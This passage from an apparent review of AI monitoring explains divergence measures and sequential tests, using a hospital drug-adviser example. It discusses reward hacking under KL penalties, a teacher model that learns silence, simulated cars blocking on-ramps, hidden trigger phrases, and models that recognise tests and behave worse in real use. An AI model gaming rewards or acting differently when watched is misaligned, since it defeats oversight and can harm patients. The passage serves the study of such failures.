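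With the tolerance set to zero, the researchers tried to detect versions of three models whose safety training they had removed. The test detected almost 80% of the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original within 2,000 replies, and it needed fewer replies to detect larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5%. The researchers then trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different set of harmless tasks, and set the tolerance to the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings. The test flagged all five versions. The most toxic version had learned tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a model that other developers had trained to refuse fewer requests. Nobody had intended this change, so a reference list of known risks might well have missed it.

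Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not suited to very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave. The test also depends on the scoring function, and would miss an increase in deception if that function measured only toxicity. They note that reliable scores for deception do not yet exist.

A sequential monitor can also report how large a difference is. *SLICE* (2026) estimates the share of substituted replies and gives an interval that the auditor may update after every reply. In a trial with two sizes of Qwen3, it ruled out a share of zero after fewer requests than two versions of Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method.

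### The differential alignment monitor

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses similar mathematics to compare two models of a system as observations arrive. "Alignment" here means that a model predicts a system accurately. At each step, both models give probabilities for the next state, and the monitor observes the state and scores the predictions. It can use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others. The monitor averages the difference between the two models' scores and computes an interval around that average.

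With a chosen probability, such as 99%, the interval contains the true average difference at every step of the run. This guarantee requires that the monitor can see every state, that the scores have fixed limits, and that the system's probabilities for the next state are settled before the models predict it. The system may change over time, and neither model has to be correct. The guarantee covers only the past, because without further assumptions, a model that has predicted well so far may predict poorly later.

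The experiments used eight simulated systems from a standard collection. Henzinger and colleagues distorted a model of each system, either by adding noise to its probabilities or by inverting them, and compared it with four references, ranging from the true model to one that gave all states the same probability. For the inverted models, the monitor decided in favor of the reference after an average of 29 to 78 observations, even with the equal-probability reference. For the noisy models, it usually needed between 63 and 562 observations. In four of 32 comparisons it reached no decision within 1,000 observations, and in three of these the reference was the true model.

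This monitor shows which of two models now predicts the adviser better, so it does not compare S with N directly. Using it in the hospital would require a second model besides N, such as one fitted to the adviser's past decisions. If that model were exactly right, N's average Brier score would be worse by the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, which is .02 for S1 and .0008 for S2. By the formula in *Alignment Monitoring*, a 99% interval for this difference would take about 6,600 patients to exclude 0 for S1 and more than 100,000 for S2. The likelihood ratio needs far fewer patients because a single violation can multiply it by 21 but barely changes the Brier score.

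Henzinger and colleagues also propose a weighted monitor that lets users choose how much each prediction and outcome counts. In one example, the model wrongly assigned zero probability to a system leaving a group of safe states. Giving more weight to departures from that group revealed the error sooner than the unweighted average did, although the interval narrowed more slowly. In the other example, the model was wrong only about states that did not affect the property of interest, and the weighted monitor correctly found no difference. A hospital could use the same method to give weight only to its allergic patients.

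## Does a large conflict value mean unacceptable behaviour?

A hospital that sees a high conflict value has to decide whether to restrict its adviser, and one that sees a low value has to decide whether to trust it. Getting from the number to either verdict takes five premises:

1. The reference model represents what is acceptable, not merely what is usual.
2. Unacceptable behavior shows up in the variables that both models contain.
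3. The number rises with the seriousness of the behavior.
4. A system that diverges little from the reference is safe.
5. The system behaves in use as it did in the cases the monitor scored.

### Building a reference for what is acceptable

Onnes and colleagues assumed that a normative model already existed when they introduced IOconfl, but someone has to build that model. Renooij (2001) points out in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* that experts are often the only available source of the probabilities, so the limits of human judgment affect the result. The number of probabilities also grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no parents needs 32, and Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025) look for ways to reduce the experts' work in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*.

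According to *Learning from incomplete data in Bayesian networks with qualitative influences*, experts can often state quite reliably whether one variable makes another more or less likely. They find this easier than giving numerical probabilities. Onnes and colleagues use such statements to improve idioms, which are reusable pieces of a network's graph with a description of the reasoning they should support. One idiom links two diseases to a shared symptom. If a patient has the symptom, finding one of the diseases should make the other less likely, because the first already explains the symptom.

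The graph alone does not guarantee this. Onnes and colleagues filled in the probability tables for lung cancer, coronary artery disease and chest pain in two ways that differed only in the probabilities of chest pain. The probability of coronary artery disease starts at 25% in both versions. In the first, chest pain raises it to 30% and lung cancer then raises it to 35%. In the second, chest pain raises it to 52% and lung cancer then lowers it to 29%.

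This difference can change whether a monitor flags a diagnosis. Suppose a clinic sees only patients with chest pain, and its adviser diagnoses coronary disease in a patient with lung cancer. The diagnosis has an IOconfl of −0.21 under the first version and 0.86 under the second, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 flags it only under the second. Onnes and colleagues require that the probability of chest pain with both diseases, multiplied by its probability with neither, not exceed the product of its probabilities with each disease alone. This rules out the first version, where the two products are .24 and .175, but allows the second, where they are .09 and .525.

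A constraint on direction does not specify the size of the effect. "An allergy makes drug A less likely" is true of the hospital's N, where allergic patients receive A with probability .01. It would also be true if that probability were .60, since other patients receive A two thirds of the time. The conflict for a violation would then be 0.14 instead of 5.91. Onnes and colleagues acknowledge that absolute constraints often suit laws and rules better, and include a legal idiom that fixes some probabilities at 0 or 1.

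If experts state only the rules, the remaining probabilities are undetermined. Onnes and Renooij's 2026 paper on filling such gaps uses the maximum entropy principle, which selects the distribution that spreads probability as evenly as the stated constraints allow. If the hospital's experts state only that 10% of patients are allergic and that 1% of those may receive A, the principle splits the other 90% equally between the two drugs, with .45 for each.

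The even split works well with the dynamic threshold, which flags a drug whose probability for the patient is below one half. Neither drug is below one half for a patient without the allergy, so the monitor flags only violations. The number of flags per thousand patients falls from 301 to 1 for an adviser that follows the original N. But the even split is not a norm either. The same adviser has a relative entropy of .074 bits against the new reference, more than S2's .067 bits against the old one. Maximum entropy makes it easier to see which numbers nobody chose, but a distribution-level measure will still count departures from them.

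An error in a number that does express a rule is worse, because it makes every measure misleading, so switching to another one would not help. Suppose the modellers mix up the two drugs for allergic patients, so N gives .099 to the violation and .001 to the correct treatment. An adviser that follows the real protocol then has a relative entropy of .65 bits and a Chan–Darwiche distance of 13.3. S2 looks better, with values of .45 bits and 8.5, because it gives allergic patients the wrong drug more often.

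Reviewers can catch this mistake because they would see 99 flags per thousand patients for treatments that the protocol requires, and would soon suspect the reference. A mistake that makes a violation look normal is harder to find because it produces no flags, so reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged cases. With that check, it is reasonable to rely on the first premise for rules that experts have confirmed, but not for the rest of the distribution.

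### Behavior outside the recorded variables

Suppose 20% of the patients without the allergy have kidney disease, and the protocol forbids drug B for them. Kidney disease is not a variable in either the monitor or its reference. Doctors who follow the protocol give B to none of these patients and to 5 in 12 of the others without the allergy, so one third of all patients without the allergy receive B, as in N. A new adviser ignores kidney disease and gives B to one third of both groups. Its distribution over allergy and drug is identical to N, so every distribution-level measure is 0, yet 60 patients in a thousand receive a drug that may damage their kidneys.

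Leaving out a variable merges cases, which can lower the divergences but never raise them. The divergence between the full distributions is therefore at least as high as the value for the recorded variables, and it could be high even when that value is low. In the experiment with CHILD by Onnes and colleagues, for example, any divergence calculated without the context would have been 0, although the system and the reference disagreed once the context was known.

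Similarly, a monitor that compared only the doses at each glucose level would have detected little wrong with the simulated insulin controller described earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove more generally that when a system's actions affect its later situations, almost no penalty based only on the actions in each situation can guarantee a minimum true reward.

An unrecorded variable can also make a large difference harmless. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies on monitoring machine-learning models, gives the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, and the monitor raises an alarm. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily shifted the traffic, nobody needs to act. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining.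 If someone has changed the data format, the data pipeline needs repair. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so distinguishing between them requires information from outside the model.

No list of variables is complete, but a hospital can start with the variables that its rules mention. If a protocol refers to kidney disease, a reference distribution that omits kidney disease cannot represent that protocol. When the conflict value is large, someone should check whether an unrecorded circumstance explains it before blaming the system.

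### Seriousness and the cost of errors

None of the divergences takes harm into account, which is why several of them put the harmless S1 further from N than S2.

The hospital can instead account for seriousness directly by having its doctors assign a harm h(x) to each combination x. The monitor then calculates the average harm, Σ S(x) × h(x). Suppose the doctors assign 100 points to drug A for an allergic patient, and 1 point to drug B for a patient without the allergy because recovery takes slightly longer with B. The table shows the total harm per thousand patients.

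| Adviser | Counting violations only | Also counting slower recovery |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 400 |
| S1 | 100 | 500 |
| S2 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| S3 | 300 | 533 |

S2 is now clearly the worst. Compared with N, S1 gives drug B to 100 more patients without the allergy, and S2 gives drug A to 20 more allergic patients. S1 would be worse than S2 only if a violation were less than five times as bad as a slower recovery. Doctors can discuss how much worse a violation is, but few will have a view on whether to square a difference or take its logarithm. S3's extra harm comes entirely from its patients, and its total would equal N's if it had the same patients as N.

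The main objection to harm weights is that people have to think of the harms in advance. If nobody had thought of the harm from ignoring kidney disease, the adviser that ignored it would have scored no worse than N. A divergence that treats all differences alike can reveal unanticipated changes, provided they affect the recorded variables. This is a good reason to calculate both, and to look more closely when divergence is high but measured harm has not increased. A simple total also lets small benefits offset serious harms, which is another reason to count violations of strict rules separately.

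For single cases, the costs of errors can determine the threshold, as they did for the Bayes factor. If p is the probability that a case is unacceptable, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, flagging the case is worthwhile if

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag every case with more than a 1% chance of being unacceptable. No conflict measure gives this probability directly, so the hospital has to estimate it for each range of scores, for instance by having reviewers judge a sample of past cases.

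The estimate also depends on the system. Suppose the hospital must either review everything that IOconfl flags with a threshold of 0 or review nothing. An adviser that follows N produces one violation among 301 flags, so reviewing is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 300 times as bad as a false alarm. S2 produces 21 violations among 321 flags, so reviewing is worthwhile if a miss is 15 times as bad. The best threshold therefore depends on how often the adviser misbehaves, which the hospital may not know when it sets up the monitor. It can start with a guess and adjust the threshold as reviewers decide cases. This may take time because, as Leest and colleagues note, the correct answers for many systems arrive late or for only some cases.

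F is not constant either. Leest and colleagues name alert fatigue as one of the main problems practitioners report, and attribute it to poorly calibrated thresholds and to tests that react to any difference between two samples. A pharmacist who has dismissed 200 flags in a row may not read the next one carefully. Each additional false alarm then not only takes time to review but also makes the pharmacist more likely to miss a flag that matters.

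### Small divergence as a sign of safety

Developers of language models test the fourth premise on a large scale when they use the KL penalty described earlier. The proxy is usually a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a reply. N is the base model that training starts from. If a small divergence from a trusted model ensured good behavior, the penalty would prevent the trained model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

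*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that training with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The update multiplies each reply's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. A reply that is impossible under the base model stays impossible, but a very improbable one can become common if its reward is high enough.

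Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the base model's replies receive a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and the highest rewards are all errors by the reward model. A trained model can then raise its average reward by at least 10 points by producing these overrated replies a little more often, in either of the following ways.

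| Reward of the extra replies | Frequency under N | Frequency under S | KL(S‖N) | χ²(S‖N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | .22 bits | 100,000 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | .0004 bits | 100,000,000 |

The more extreme the mistake, the less often the model needs to make it and the smaller the relative entropy becomes. The relative entropy can get arbitrarily close to zero while the reward grows without limit and the replies are no better than before. This doesn't happen when the reward distribution has light tails. If the probability of a reward above t were 2^−t, the relative entropy would be about 10 bits in both rows.

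Kwa and colleagues then examined two real reward models and found that their rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences to which the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best sequence they found in 1% of its replies would have a relative entropy of 19.3 bits and gain less than .03 points of reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it may have missed worse mistakes. The theory predicts that training will improve quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but earlier experiments had found that quality declines when training goes too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, and that the replies with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones.

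In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a different problem. The base model only approximates the people whose behavior developers trust, and relative entropy does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In the hospital example, let T be a strict version of the protocol that gives violations a probability of 0. The relative entropy of T from N is only .0014 bits, and that of an adviser that follows N exactly is 0. Yet the adviser's relative entropy from T is infinite, because the adviser sometimes gives an allergic patient drug A.

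In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the base model Mixtral. The teacher earned a reward for each student reply that a small sentiment model judged positive. Cohen and colleagues set a firm limit on the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation, instead of penalising it. The limit was either 14.4 or 28.9 bits (10 or 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms).

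With the higher limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, giving half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. Once the conversation had gone silent, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With the lower limit, the teacher also tended towards silence but could not maintain it as consistently. GPT-3.5, another language model, preferred the untrained Mixtral to the trained teacher in 84.7% of transcript pairs at the lower limit and 88.7% at the higher one.

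A divergence of 14.4 bits corresponds roughly to making a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the trained model was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. They found that silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same limit, although the divergence per token was lower. A developer who watches only the average divergence per token could therefore miss the change. The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the teacher had learned too little. Silence is a mild failure, though far from what the teacher was supposed to do.

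The theoretical part of the paper explains why more data may not help. An ideal predictor that has never seen a certain kind of situation must assign some probability to simple behaviors that people would avoid there, and a system in training can amplify those behaviors. The proof applies to a predictor that no computer can run, and the proposed remedy is also impractical so far, but its idea is useful for a monitor. The remedy replaces the single reference with a set of plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the trusted distribution is in the set, the divergence from this cautious reference is never lower than the divergence from the trusted one. Similarly, a hospital whose experts disagree about a drug could use the strictest estimate.

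Cohen and colleagues show that total variation is even worse as a limit. With a total variation limit of .02, a system can shift .02 of its probability to the behavior with the highest reward, even if the reference never produces that behavior. S2's excess violations are of this kind.

Chi-squared offers more protection. For any harm h, the increase in average harm from N to S is at most

σ × √χ²(S‖N)

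where σ is the standard deviation of the harm under N. This extends the earlier chi-squared limit on the probability of a violation to harms of any size. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, σ is finite and chi-squared rises as the mistakes become more extreme, so a limit on it would prevent the exploit. The protection has limits of its own. If the probability of a reward above t fell only as 1/t^1.5, σ would be infinite, and the same trick would work against chi-squared too.

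Laidlaw and colleagues use a related inequality for a reward that is imperfect but correlated with the true one under the base system. Let r be the correlation and g the gain in the imperfect reward, in standard deviations. The true reward is certain to improve if

g > √[ (1 − r²) × χ²(S‖N) ]

This condition is demanding because the gain g can never exceed the square root of chi-squared. The system must achieve more than 87% of the largest gain its divergence permits if the correlation is .5, and more than 44% if it is .9. A small chi-squared divergence alone guarantees only that the true reward cannot fall by much, measured in its own standard deviations.

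One of their experiments simulated traffic in which a few self-driving cars earned a reward for raising the average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The true reward, based on commuting times, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With a penalty on the joint distribution of situations and actions, the true reward rose to −1,150 for chi-squared and −1,250 for KL. When the penalty covered only the situations, chi-squared reached only −2,180, compared with a median of −1,340 for KL. But the chi-squared results were steadier, while the KL results varied so widely that at least one of the five training runs must have gone badly wrong.

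Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak. They train a system against the worst true reward compatible with the correlation, and they report better worst-case results than the chi-squared method in five environments. That comparison favors their method because it uses the same worst case they train against, but they also report higher and more consistent average rewards over a wide range of correlations. Their formula gives a tighter lower limit on the true reward, but this limit becomes positive under the same condition on g, so it does not guarantee improvement for any additional systems. Neither method has a guarantee for behavior that the base system never shows, because a correlation measured under the base system contains no information about it.

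Small divergence is evidence of safety only if we also know that the reference is close to what people trust and that no behavior the reference makes very rare is extremely harmful. A hospital with a short list of serious errors can more easily estimate how often those errors occur than establish either fact.

### From the scored cases to actual use

A monitor's estimate describes the period and the inputs it came from. Leest and colleagues note that changes in a model's inputs or predictions can be harmless. Concept drift, where the correct output for a given input changes, usually makes a model perform worse. It is hard to detect because the correct outputs are often unknown.

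Concept drift can also make the reference out of date. Suppose an infection becomes resistant to drug A. Patients stop recovering, but the adviser's advice and the probabilities in N don't change, so every conflict measure stays the same. Only data on outcomes, or an expert who revises the protocol, would reveal the problem.

A conditional measure with fixed weights can allow for a change in the mix of patients, but only if the earlier log contains enough patients of each kind. An adviser that the hospital has checked on adults may treat children quite differently, and a low value for adults is no evidence about how it treats children. The adviser can also change. Onnes describes a learning system as one that may later give a different output for the same input, so the hospital has to repeat its measurements after each update.

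Tests on invented patients can also mislead. If an adviser gives drug A to none of 300 invented allergic patients, and it treats invented patients like real ones, its true rate of violations is probably below 1%, since an adviser with a rate of 1% would pass such a test only 5% of the time. But a language model might recognize a test from details such as an unusually tidy record, and then follow N in the test and behave like S2 on the ward. In that case, a larger test would make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

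The hospital can look for such a gap by comparing the adviser's recommendations for invented patients with those for real ones. If it recommends drug A for 1 of 100 invented allergic patients and 21 of 100 real ones, chance is not a plausible explanation. This comparison does not need N, but the patients in the two groups must be similar. Resubmitting real records as tests is better than inventing new ones, because it gives the system fewer clues that it is being tested.

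Neither approach can detect a change that has not happened yet. The proof by Cohen and colleagues relies on a system that imitates the trusted behavior until some simple event first occurs, and then pursues its reward. No measure could detect the switch in a log from before the event.

This is the best argument for Onnes's preference for scoring outputs while the system is in use. A case-level monitor that flags drug A for allergic patients will flag the first violation after the switch, however well the adviser behaved before. To protect that patient, the hospital also has to hold the prescription until someone reviews the flag.
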